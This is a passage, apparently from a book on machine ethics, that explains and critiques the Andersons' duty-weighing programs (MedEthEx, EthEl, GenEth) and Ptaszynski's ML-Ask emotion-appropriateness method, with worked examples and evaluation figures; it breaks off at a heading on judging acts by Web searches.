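Participants in the frustration study had agreed to test a game but weren't told it was designed to frustrate them. Klein considered this necessary because people who are asked to feel frustrated won't feel it authentically. MIT's committee on human subjects approved the experiment. Afterwards, Klein explained its purpose to the participants and allowed them to withdraw their data, which one person did.

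Once the agent was running, however, players decided how much to reveal, and a furious player could select a low level of frustration. Klein and colleagues named automatic recognition of frustration as an important next step. That would remove much of this control, because it is much harder to stop one's voice from shaking than to choose a false answer from a menu.

Cowie describes two duties that the philosophers Holger Baumann and Sabine Döring derived from respect for autonomy. People should respect one another's control over who has access to information about their emotions, and anyone who obtains such information must not use it to exploit the person's vulnerabilities. Baumann and Döring conclude that an emotion-sensing system should do nothing that its users, as autonomous persons, do not or cannot endorse.

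Carson Reynolds and Picard had already proposed a way to obtain this endorsement in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004). They argued that every emotion-sensing system reflects its designer's moral decisions about which emotions to recognise, who may see the results and what to do with them. In an ethical contract, the designer and user agree on these decisions. The idea comes from contractualism, the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people could agree to. For a call centre that analyses its workers' voices, such a contract might allow the software to detect stress, but only show the result to the worker and only use it to suggest a break.

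Reynolds and Picard compared systems that had an ethical contract with a control that lacked one. People reported that the systems with a contract respected their privacy significantly more. This supports the idea that users care about the terms, but the ratings measure users' impressions, not how a system treats their data. A company that secretly broke its contract could get the same high rating until somebody found out. Agreement also means less when refusal has serious consequences. A call-centre worker who would lose her job by saying no has not consented in the sense contractualists mean.

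Even a willing user needs to know how well the system works. Cowie compares emotion detectors with lie detectors, which were much more likely to stigmatise innocent people than to identify guilty ones, although many people believed in them. An accurate detector can still lead to unfair judgements. If it records that the call-centre worker was angry at 10:15 but not that a customer had just insulted her, her manager may assume that the anger was unjustified. Cowie points out that nobody can judge whether her anger was fair without knowing its cause.

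## MedEthEx and EthEl: learning how to weigh medical duties

Bickmore wrote Laura's replies in advance, which works when the considerate reply is much the same for every user. But when a patient refuses a medicine, the right response depends on why she is refusing and what may happen if she doesn't take it. Susan Leigh Anderson, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen built programs that calculate a response from moral duties. These programs reason about what somebody ought to do, a decision that SIROCCO left to the engineer, though they have no model of emotion and hold little conversation.

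### From pleasure to duties

The earliest was Jeremy, which the project's website, Machine Ethics, dates to 2004. It follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure, counting everyone equally. For each person affected, the full calculation multiplies the intensity of the pleasure by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results:

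net pleasure = sum of (intensity × duration × probability)

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a version with simpler inputs that leaves out duration. The user rates each person's pleasure from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Suppose a mother has promised to take her two children to see their grandmother on Sunday, but the weather is good and the children want to go to the beach. The mother has no preference.

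| Person | Beach | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Older child | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Younger child | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Grandmother | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Jeremy would recommend the beach. The promise matters only because it may make the grandmother more disappointed. Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine might follow Bentham's theory better than people do, because it would calculate strictly and without favouritism. But like most ethicists, they rejected the theory because it can permit serious violations of individual rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

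Their next program, W.D., could take the promise into account. Named after W. D. Ross, it weighs his seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. The promise counts in favour of the visit, and the children's pleasure in favour of the beach.

That still doesn't answer the mother's question, because Ross only tells people to use their intuition when duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues object that this would let her do whatever she liked and then claim that the duty supporting her choice was the most important. Susan Anderson told UConn Today, her university's news service, that Ross's theory had not been widely adopted because it lacked a decision principle. The team decided to learn one from cases.

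### A patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx, their medical adviser, handles one type of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

The team took the duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which lists four, compared with Ross's seven. They set justice aside and kept non-maleficence (the duty not to harm), beneficence (the duty to do good) and respect for autonomy. They chose medicine partly because they thought medical ethicists agreed with one another more than ethicists in other fields did.

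MedEthEx scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

| Value | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve the patient's life significantly | Accepts a fully autonomous decision |
| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Accepts a decision that is not fully autonomous |
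| 0 | No likely effect on harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| −1 | Likely to allow some preventable harm | The other action would have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely to allow severe preventable harm | The other action would have improved it significantly | Not used |

The autonomy column has no −2 because nobody in this dilemma forces a treatment on the patient. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as family pressure or lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

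In this dilemma, harm and benefit can each have three levels and autonomy can have two, so there are 18 possible cases. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them. They took the right answers from the work of the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from Susan Anderson, whose views, they wrote, reflected a general consensus.

For each case, MedEthEx subtracts the values of the wrong action from those of the right one. A positive difference means the duty favours the right action. The last column lists the differences for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

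| Patient | Right action | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
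| Refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

### How four verdicts became a rule

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples labelled true or false. Each verdict supplied one example of each kind. For the religious patient, "accepting is preferable to trying again" is true, and the same statement with the actions swapped is false.

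The program starts with a rule so general that every action is preferable to every other. The rule sets a minimum for each of the three differences, and all the minimums start at −4, the lowest possible value. It therefore covers the true examples but also the false ones, and the program raises the minimums until it covers only true ones:

1. To cover the religious patient, the program raises the minimum for autonomy to 3. A minimum of 2 would also let the doctor accept the refusals of chemotherapy and surgery, which the ethicists considered wrong.
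2. This leaves out the patient who believed the rumours, because accepting his refusal has an advantage of only 2 for autonomy. The program adds an alternative set of minimums for him. It sets the minimum for harm at −1 to keep out the chemotherapy patient, and the minimum for benefit at −3 to keep out the surgery patient.
3. It adds two more alternatives in the same way, to cover the cases in which the doctor should try again.

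In the finished rule, H, B and A stand for one action's values for harm, benefit and autonomy minus the other action's. The first action is preferable if any row of the table is true. (Minimums of −4 exclude nothing, so the table omits them.)

| Condition | Case it came from |
|---|---|
| A ≥ 3 | Antibiotic |
| H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1 | Virus |
| H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2 | Chemotherapy |
| B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2 | Facial surgery |

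Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated the principle before. Anderson and colleagues add that it supports Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them, since a harm difference of 1 is enough to justify challenging a refusal, while a benefit difference must reach 3. This support is weak because the rule could only reproduce an asymmetry already in the ethicists' verdicts.

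Suppose a farmer steps on a rusty nail and refuses a tetanus injection because he can't afford it. Lack of money is an external constraint, so his refusal is not fully autonomous. The injection may save his life but won't otherwise improve it. Trying again to persuade him therefore scores +2 for avoiding harm, 0 for doing good and −1 for respecting autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, 0 and +1.

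H = 2 − (−2) = 4

B = 0 − 0 = 0

A = −1 − 1 = −2

These values satisfy the chemotherapy row, so MedEthEx would recommend trying again. If the farmer had refused because of a long-standing religious belief, accepting would score +2 for autonomy and A would be −3. The antibiotic row would then favour accepting, and no row would favour trying again.

The advice to persuade the farmer is not much use, because he can't pay for the injection. A good nurse would try to find him a free one, but MedEthEx compares only two actions, and that isn't one of them.

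### Would fixed weights have done?

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues rejected this method because it cannot express how the duties are related. Two of their own training cases are enough to show the problem. Call the weights h, b and a. In the chemotherapy case, harm and benefit together have to outweigh autonomy:

2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b > a

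In the antibiotic case, autonomy has to outweigh the other two:

4h + 4b < 3a, so h + b < 0.75a

No positive weights satisfy both conditions on this scale, which scores accepting a fully autonomous refusal only one point higher than accepting a doubtful one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would produce the right answer in all 18 cases. The logical rule is still easier to read than three weights, and a doctor could check it without arithmetic.

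The learned rule also gave the right answers in the 14 cases outside the training set, but most of those cases were easy. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, she should certainly accept one when less is at stake. That reasoning settles eight of the 14. Similar reasoning settles four more, such as a case in which a patient's refusal of chemotherapy is doubtful and the treatment would have prevented even greater harm.

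Only two cases required the program to go beyond this. In both, a doubtful refusal risks harm but doesn't deprive the patient of a benefit, as with the farmer who can't pay. The chemotherapy patient risked both harm and the loss of a benefit, but the program treated harm alone as enough in the two new cases. The ethicists agreed, but two successes are little evidence that the method generalises well.

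### Questions instead of numbers

MedEthEx asks the nurse questions about the case, so she doesn't have to enter numbers. Each duty has its own chart of questions, and each answer leads either to another question or to a value. For autonomy in the farmer's case, the program might ask whether he understands what could happen without the injection, and then whether anything outside his control is influencing him. When the nurse answers that he has no money, the chart assigns +1 to accepting his refusal.

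Once it has all the values, the program checks whether one action is preferable under the rule, then presents its answer with a justification. Every row of the rule comes from a case, so the nurse could trace the advice back to the chemotherapy patient, whereas Weizenbaum's users had no such source to examine. She could then decide for herself whether the farmer's situation is really similar.

Anderson and colleagues started with an adviser partly because they expected the public to more readily accept a machine that only gives advice than one that acts. A human user can also supply facts that a machine would struggle to collect, and an adviser can leave a decision to the user when even the experts disagree. A later program reused these medical cases and added a calculation of emotion.

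### EthEl reminds and reports

EthEl acts on its own conclusions. It reminds an elderly patient to take a medicine and, if she ignores the reminders, decides whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons reused the rule from MedEthEx by treating notification as equivalent to trying again.

The overseer enters the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable), and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and the number of hours before the patient would lose that benefit. EthEl uses these figures to raise the values for reminding and notifying as time passes, and to lower those for doing nothing. It acts when the differences satisfy the rule.

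As an invented example, suppose that the effect of missing a dose builds up steadily, reaching its full level after eight hours, and that notifying has the same autonomy values as trying again to persuade a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous. If the harm could be considerable, the value for notifying rises from 0 to 2 over the eight hours, while the value for not notifying falls from 0 to −2. The difference reaches 1, the minimum in the chemotherapy row, after two hours.

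| Effect of missing the dose | EthEl notifies the overseer after |
|---|---|
| Considerable harm | 2 hours |
| Some harm | 4 hours |
| No harm, but loss of a large benefit | 6 hours |
| No harm, and loss of a small benefit | Never |

This is a sensible pattern. The system lets a patient skip her vitamins undisturbed but soon messages the doctor if she misses a heart tablet. An ordinary timer would treat both missed doses the same way.

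But none of these inputs records why the patient is refusing. The rule from MedEthEx permits a challenge only when the refusal is not fully autonomous, so EthEl has to treat every ignored reminder as that kind of refusal. It would report the religious patient in the first training case just as it would report a confused one. The patient may reasonably feel that a machine has informed on her, but the mistake does less harm than it would in a program that gave the medicine itself, because the doctor can still ask for her reasons.

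The Andersons installed the principle in Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. According to the Moral Machines blog post *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), Nao could find and walk to a patient, bring her medicine, talk to her and e-mail the overseer when necessary. Anderson and Anderson (2010) claimed in Scientific American that Nao was the first robot programmed with an ethical principle.

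EthEl is an explicit ethical agent by Moor's definition, because it applies a stored principle to work out what to do. It is a very limited one, since it can apply the principle only to reminders and notifications. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) extends the method to other decisions. In that paper, Nao chooses among six actions by scoring each on seven duties.

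### GenEth and the five ethicists

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale. GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, names the morally relevant features and states which of two actions is right. From this, GenEth infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature, then learns a rule much as MedEthEx did.

GenEth also detects contradictions. Suppose an ethicist is working out when a car should take control from a speeding driver. She enters one case in which it should, and another in which it should not because the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. If the only features are the speed limit and the driver's autonomy, GenEth may represent the two cases identically, even though they have opposite answers. The ethicist then has to find a difference, such as the danger to the passenger, and GenEth adds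 it as a new feature. If the cases differ only in degree, she can widen the scale of an existing feature instead.

To test the resulting rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for testing whether a machine can think. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

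One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions, so without her, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases. Agreement on these shows that outside ethicists shared the verdicts the program had learned from, but does not test whether the program can handle a new case.

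Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the score by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features more clearly. This might remove some misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier, because an ethicist would no longer have to notice those features herself.

The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma with which the project began. Anderson and Anderson reply that nobody is likely to hand such a sensitive decision to an autonomous system, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly in the three areas where such systems are more likely to work. This is a reasonable defence of GenEth, but it makes MedEthEx look less secure. The team had chosen medicine in 2006 partly because its ethicists agreed so much, and had assumed that they agreed about refusals of treatment.

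### Few cases, chosen numbers and expert agreement

Few cases have a verdict that ethicists agree on, and Anderson and Anderson argue that inductive logic programming works better than statistical methods when there are few examples. They treat the answers to new cases as provisional, and an ethicist can correct the rule by entering another case. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people keep revising their principles and their judgements about particular cases in light of each other.

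In the meantime, a learned rule can contradict itself, as the driving rule does. GenEth learned from six cases that taking control is preferable whenever it keeps the car in its lane noticeably better, regardless of other considerations. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and taking control would hold the car on its course. The rule ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone because of the lane condition, but also ranks leaving the driver alone above taking control because of another condition about preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule from so few cases cannot cover everything. A seventh case would probably fix this fault, but somebody would have to think of the situation before a car encountered it.

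The numbers are a more serious weakness, because people supply them and small changes can reverse the answer. In the chemotherapy case, the team counted the lost months of life both as a harm (dying sooner) and as a lost benefit (a longer life). Someone else might count them only as a modest benefit. Trying again would then have differences of 0, +2 and −2. These match the virus case, where the right answer was to accept the refusal, so the program would have two identical cases with opposite verdicts.

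The facial surgery case depends just as heavily on a judgement that the program cannot make. The doctor believes that depression explains the refusal. If she decided instead that the patient had thought it through and was content with his face, the refusal would count as fully autonomous and MedEthEx would recommend accepting it. As with Truth-Teller, a person has to decide how to describe the case before the program can assess it.

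The Andersons regard collecting such facts as a separate challenge for artificial intelligence. Anderson and colleagues expected health workers to have the information they needed, and designed the charts of questions to help them use it. The charts probably do help, since a nurse who might have overlooked the farmer's lack of money would at least have to consider it. GenEth can also expose an inconsistency like the one between the chemotherapy and virus cases and make the ethicist resolve it, but it cannot determine which resolution is right.

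The method deliberately relies on experts. In the 2021 interview (Anderson and colleagues), Susan Anderson says that human beings are not ideal and that machines should do better than copy them. She and Michael Anderson also argued in 2014 that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, they think a machine should not decide. GenEth can then help show whether the ethicists see different features, rate them differently or weigh them differently.

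This restriction is wise, but somebody has to establish that a consensus exists, and five ethicists are a small sample for that. Patients, who have to live with the decisions, took no part in the test. A consensus can also be mistaken. Respect for autonomy became one of the medical duties as part of what Anderson and colleagues call a recent shift away from paternalism, the older view that the doctor knows best. If the team had collected its verdicts from doctors before that shift, the same method might have produced a rule that favored continuing to press the religious patient to take his antibiotic. The Andersons answer that the rule can change when ethicists change their minds, since the ethicists can enter the case again with a new verdict.

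## ML-Ask and the test of whether an emotion fits its situation

EthEl could not tell a frightened patient from a bored one. By the late 2000s, many other programs could recognise emotions from faces, voices or bodily signals. Michal Ptaszynski and his colleagues at Hokkaido University in Japan thought recognition alone was not much use. A program that labels a crying man as sad is wrong if he is chopping an onion. Even a correct label does not determine the right reply, because a user who writes that she is happy may have passed an exam or heard that someone she hates is ill.

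In *Towards Context Aware Emotional Intelligence in Machines*, Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues (2009) tried to give a conversational agent a way to judge whether an emotion fits its situation. They started from the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer's theory of emotional intelligence, which begins with perceiving emotions and ends with regulating them. Perceiving includes judging whether an expressed emotion is appropriate, a step that earlier software had skipped. Their reason for including this step came from the philosopher Robert Solomon. Anger at an insult may be warranted, while a parent's anger at a child who did nothing wrong is not, and the two call for different responses.

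Their method uses a program called ML-Ask to identify the emotion in the user's sentence, and a Web search to estimate which emotions people usually express about such a situation. If the user's emotion is among them, the agent sympathises. Otherwise, it questions the user's reaction.

### Markers first, then emotion words

ML-Ask first looks for markers that show a sentence is emotional but not which emotion it expresses. They include interjections, swear words, endearments, exclamation marks and mimetic words such as *wakuwaku*, for a pounding heart. The hand-made list has 907 markers (Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues, *ML-Ask*, 2011). If a sentence contains none, the program classifies it as unemotional and stops.

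Otherwise it looks for words that describe an emotion. These come from Akira Nakamura's 1993 dictionary of Japanese emotive expressions, which sorts them into ten types: joy, anger, sadness, fear, shame, liking, dislike, excitement, relief and surprise.

*Contextual affect analysis* (Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues, 2010) gives the example *Kono hon saa, sugee kowakatta yo. Maji kowasugi*, roughly meaning that the book was a killer and just too scary. ML-Ask finds five markers (*saa*, *sugee*, *yo*, *maji* and *-sugi*) and gives the remark an emotional strength of 5, the maximum. The dictionary lists *kowai*, "scary", under fear, so the program reports fear. A reader of horror novels might well have meant the remark as praise.

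Because of the order of the two steps, "I am sad" counts as unemotional when written without a marker, even though it names the emotion. Someone in shock after a death might write this way.

### What people write about a broken computer

The second half of the method came from Wenhan Shi, a member of the group. It uses Web mining, the automatic extraction of information from large numbers of Web pages, to find out which emotions people associate with a situation. It works in four steps:

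1. The program cuts the user's sentence into phrases, from the whole sentence down to groups of three words.
2. If a phrase ends in a verb or an adjective, the program adds a word ending that expresses cause, so that "the computer broke" becomes something like "because the computer broke". Japanese writers often say how they felt after such an ending. Shi compared eleven of these endings and kept the five that most often accompanied emotion words, which together covered over 90 per cent of the cases.
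3. It searches Google for each version and collects up to 100 snippets, the short extracts in a list of search results. Five endings give up to 500 snippets per phrase.
4. It counts the expressions from Nakamura's dictionary in the snippets and ranks the emotion types. The 2010 article keeps only the top three and treats the rest as noise.

For the sentence "Oh no, the PC has broken", the snippets contained 133 emotion expressions.

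| Emotion type | Expressions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 28 | 21% |
| Sadness | 26 | 20% |
| Dislike | 16 | 12% |
| All other types together | 63 | 47% |

These are believable reactions to a broken computer. But fear ranked above sadness by only two expressions, and the program discards nearly half of what it found. The ranking also depends on Nakamura's dictionary, which has many more expressions for dislike than for shame, so shame is less likely to reach the top three even where people often feel it. And the program counts words near a phrase without checking whose emotion they describe.

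### Sympathy or a challenge

Ptaszynski and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four invented messages.

| What the user expresses | ML-Ask | Web search | Verdict | Agent's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy at passing an exam | Joy | Joy, excitement | Appropriate | Shares the joy |
| Hatred of a man who humiliated her in public | Dislike | Anger, dislike | Appropriate | Tells her she has reason to be angry |
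| Happiness at the thought of a man dying of cancer | Joy | Fear, sadness | Inappropriate | Asks if she is sure she really feels that |
| Boredom after winning a prize | Dislike, depression | Excitement, joy | Inappropriate | Tells her she should be happy |

Requiring the same emotion type on both sides is strict, because people easily confuse neighbouring emotions such as anger and irritation, though they seldom confuse admiration with loathing. The group therefore added a coarser comparison based on the psychologist James Russell's model, which classifies emotions by valence (how positive or negative the emotion is) and activation (how aroused or calm the person is). Excitement is positive and activated, relief is positive and calm, anger is negative and activated, and gloom is negative and calm. Types that don't clearly belong in one of these quadrants can occupy two neighbouring ones.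 Dislike, for example, occupies both negative quadrants.

Suppose a user writes that her computer has broken and she is furious. The top three emotion types for a broken computer are fear, sadness and dislike, so anger fails the strict comparison. It passes the coarser one because it shares a quadrant with dislike. If she is instead relieved because her employer will finally have to buy her a better machine, the program classifies her emotion as inappropriate, since relief shares no quadrant with any of the three. Mentioning the new machine might not change this, because a search for her whole sentence would probably find nothing, and the counts would then come from shorter phrases about broken computers.

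### Ninety sentences

To test ML-Ask, the group asked 30 people to remember or imagine conversations with people they knew and each write down one emotional sentence, one unemotional sentence and one of any kind. The writers labelled the emotions in their own sentences. About ten other people then labelled each sentence, which gave a human score for comparison.

| Task | ML-Ask | Other people |
|---|---|---|
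| Emotional or not, F-score | 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
| Type of emotion, precision | 0.62 | 0.84 on average |
| Type of emotion, recall | 0.35 | 0.64 on average |
| Type of emotion, F-score | 0.45 | 0.72 on average |

ML-Ask was about as good as the best human readers at detecting emotional sentences. It missed about a quarter of them, but 95 per cent of the sentences it labelled emotional were. Detection may have been easier in this test than in real conversation, because people who are asked to write an emotional sentence are likely to add an exclamation mark. The program was much worse than people at identifying the type of emotion, and people themselves found only 64 per cent of the emotions the writers intended.

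Web mining can also help to identify the user's emotion. Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues (2009), in *A System for Affect Analysis of Utterances in Japanese*, report that it raised ML-Ask's score for emotion types from 63 to 85 per cent of the human level. But an agent could not safely use the Web both to identify an emotion and to check whether it fits the situation, because an emotion inferred from what people usually feel will always pass a check against what people usually feel.

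On its own, the Web search found a suitable emotion for 72 per cent of the sentences. Here the standard was the other people's labels, since the aim was to find the common reaction and not the writer's. A result counted as correct if just one of the extracted types was among those labels, or if the result agreed with the majority. That is a low bar. Suppose the readers' labels for a sentence covered three of the ten types. Three types drawn at random would then include at least one of them with a probability of

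1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) ≈ 0.71

The readers may have used fewer labels than that, which would make 72 per cent a better result than it looks. Neither the 2009 paper nor the 2010 article gives a figure for chance.

### Twenty conversations and ten raters

The group then tried the whole method on conversations. Thirteen students each exchanged ten turns with two agents, Modalin and Pundalin. *Towards Socialized Machines*, by Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues, describes how Modalin makes small talk by searching the Web for words that often occur near the user's own and fitting them into sentence templates. For example, it might find "snow" when somebody mentions that Sapporo is cold. Pundalin is Modalin with a pun generator added.

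ML-Ask found no specific emotion in six of the 26 conversations, which left 20. Ten other students read each of these and said whether the user's emotions were positive or negative, which emotions they were, and whether they were appropriate. The first two measures in the table concern ML-Ask alone, and the last two concern the whole system's verdicts. The middle columns give the number of conversations in which a given number of raters agreed with the program.

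| Measure | 7–10 raters | 4–6 | 1–3 | None | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative emotion | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 95% |
| Type of emotion | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Appropriateness, by emotion type | 3 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 45% | 85% |
| Appropriateness, by valence and activation | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 50% | 80% |

The strict score counts a conversation as correct if at least four of the ten raters agreed with the program, and the lenient score requires only one. Ptaszynski and colleagues call the results for appropriateness very encouraging. They defend the threshold of four by arguing that each of those raters had to match the program's result exactly, but the threshold still allows six of the ten to disagree. A clear majority of at least seven raters supported the program's verdict on appropriateness in only three conversations when it was judged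 by emotion type, and in six when it was judged by valence and activation.

If ten raters answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, four or more would agree with the program 83 per cent of the time, and at least one would agree almost every time. The program scored well below 83 per cent on the strict measure. Perhaps the raters had to match its emotion label as well as its verdict, which would make agreement harder, or perhaps they tended to disagree with it. Either way, the lenient scores of 80 and 85 per cent mean very little.

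The group knew about this problem. A year earlier, in *Double Standpoint Evaluation Method for Affect Analysis Systems* (Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues, 2008), they had scored ML-Ask by a rival team's method, which required only two favourable votes out of five. ML-Ask scored 97 per cent, and they wrote that they would feel insecure about choosing a method that inflated their results. They also warned against asking outsiders what a speaker felt, because only the speaker can give the right answer. Yet outsiders answered all three questions in the conversation test. Outsiders can reasonably judge appropriateness, but the 13 users would have been better judges of their own feelings.

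By emotion type, the strict score for appropriateness was six out of ten with Modalin and three out of ten with Pundalin, which told jokes. Ten conversations per agent are too few to be sure of the difference, but jokes probably made the task harder, since people trading puns often express emotions they don't mean.

The group ran the analysis on finished conversations, so neither agent could use the verdicts to offer sympathy or challenge a user. The test can't show whether users would have welcomed being told how they should feel.

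### "Don't give up!"

ML-Ask originally mishandled negation, as ELIZA did. It labelled "Don't give up!" as dislike because its dictionary lists "give up" under that emotion.

The 2010 article deals with this through contextual valence shifters, words and phrases that change the emotional direction or strength of an expression. Negations such as "not" and "never" reverse the direction, and intensifiers such as "very" strengthen the emotion. When ML-Ask finds a negation attached to an emotion word, it moves the emotion to the opposite quadrant of Russell's model, reversing both valence and activation. Dislike occupies both negative quadrants, so the program moves "Don't give up!" to both positive ones and reports joy and liking. The person who wrote the sentence had labelled it joy and excitement, so the program now gets one of the two emotions right instead of neither.

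The rule goes wrong when a negation means the absence of an emotion. "I'm not angry" would move from negative and activated to positive and calm, where relief belongs, but a father who says this to his son may be disappointed. The program is still in use, and the PyPI page for the current version, *ML-Ask Official*, lists about 4,700 emotion expressions and 108 negation patterns. The page's example is a sentence meaning "I don't dislike him", which the program converts into joy and liking, though most people would take it to mean something less warm.

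Few of the 90 test sentences contained shifters, so the F-score for emotion types rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. In the conversation test, the strict score for appropriateness by valence rose from 45 to 50 per cent, a difference of one conversation out of 20. The 2009 paper had already reported 50 per cent on this measure without shifters, so the gain is no bigger than the discrepancy between two reports of the same experiment.

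*A Pragmatic Approach to Implementation of Emotional Intelligence in Machines* (Ptaszynski, Rzepka and Araki, 2009) reports a larger gain, with an accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent after the group added shifters and restricted the search to blogs. Bloggers often write about their own feelings, so the restriction may account for most of the gain. The paper is two pages long and does not describe the test.

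### Usual emotions and fitting ones

An emotion is usual in a situation if most people would feel it there, and fitting if the situation really has what the emotion responds to, such as a danger for fear or a wrong for anger. Usual emotions are often fitting, as when people fear bears because bears are dangerous. But after a false rumour that a brand of rice is poisoned, thousands of people may write that they are frightened, and their fear is usual but not fitting because the rice is safe. A man with a severe nut allergy may be the only person in his office who is afraid of a colleague's birthday cake, but his fear is fitting because the cake could harm him.

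The program measures which emotions people usually express when they write about a situation, though Ptaszynski and colleagues use the word "appropriate". It treats any emotion missing from the list its search produces as inappropriate. It would probably find that pages about birthday cake express joy, and classify the man's fear as inappropriate.

The cancer example makes the program look more moral than it is. Its question to the user resembles a rebuke for wishing somebody dead, but the program contains no rule against that. Unlike programs that follow the OCC model, it stores no standards. It has only found that people who write about dying of cancer tend to mention fear and sadness. If enough people wrote that they were delighted by a hated politician's illness, the program would classify the delight as appropriate, and the agent would express delight too. In Moor's terms, it is not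 an explicit ethical agent. Its competence is in recognising emotions and estimating which ones are common.

Suppose a son nurses his father through two years of cancer and, after his father dies, writes that he is relieved it is over. Relief is a positive emotion, but the search would probably return fear and sadness, as it did for the user who wanted a man to die. The program would then classify the son's relief as not fitting the situation, just as it did the other user's joy, and the agent might ask him whether he was sure that was what he really felt. A person would see at once that the son's relief comes from love and the other user's joy from hatred, but the program can't distinguish them because it doesn't represent the reason for an emotion.

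The group's example of an inappropriate negative emotion is feeling depressed because Easter is coming. Most people look forward to Easter, but sadness would be appropriate for a widow whose husband always cooked the Easter lunch, even if her message did not mention him.

The test can also fail because the majority can be wrong about what deserves anger. Suppose a firm gives its male staff a bonus every spring and its female staff flowers. If nearly everyone who writes about getting flowers at work is pleased, a woman who is angry about them will fail the test, although her anger may fit a real injustice that her colleagues have not noticed. Student raters who share the common reaction would not notice this fault. The counts are also worthless as a guide wherever people are afraid to publish what they feel.

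The raters occasionally classified fear as positive and joy as negative, and Ptaszynski and colleagues took this as proof that context determines an emotion's valence. They are probably right, but their program assigns most emotion types to a fixed place on Russell's scale before it processes any context.

The group later moved closer to the idea of fit. *Towards computational fronesis* (2013), named after *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, discusses future uses such as artificial tutors. It argues that a tutor has to check whom a student's emotion is directed at, as well as whether the emotion suits the conversation. Aristotle thought that anger could be right only if it was directed at the right person, for the right reason and to the right degree. A student who is angry with himself over a wrong answer needs different help from one who is angry with a tutor for marking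 a right answer wrong. A tutor cannot distinguish between these students by counting the emotions that people mention near the words "wrong answer".

The common reaction to a situation is still some evidence of which emotion fits it, and a reasonable first guess for an agent that knows nothing else about its user. Most people who feel bad about a broken computer have lost something, and a program can look up that reaction without anyone writing a rule about computers by hand. The same advantage attracted Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, two members of the group, to judging acts by similar searches.

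The agent could do harm when the user's emotion differs from its guess. The group wanted it to help people manage their emotions, which assumes that the emotion needs correcting. But its verdicts met even a generous standard only about half the time, so it would often correct people who were right. It would do better to treat a mismatch as a sign that it is missing a fact, and ask the user. If it asked the man in the office what worried him about the cake, he could tell it about his allergy.

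## Judging acts by what people write on the Web

ML-Ask's Web search estimated how people usually feel about a situation. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University wanted to use such searches to judge the acts of people and machines. Their program searches the Web for an act, counts the good and bad things that writers mention after it, and judges the act by whichever are more common. It could learn from anyone who wrote online, whereas MedEthEx had learned from the verdicts of a few ethicists.

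### Mr. Internet and warm beer

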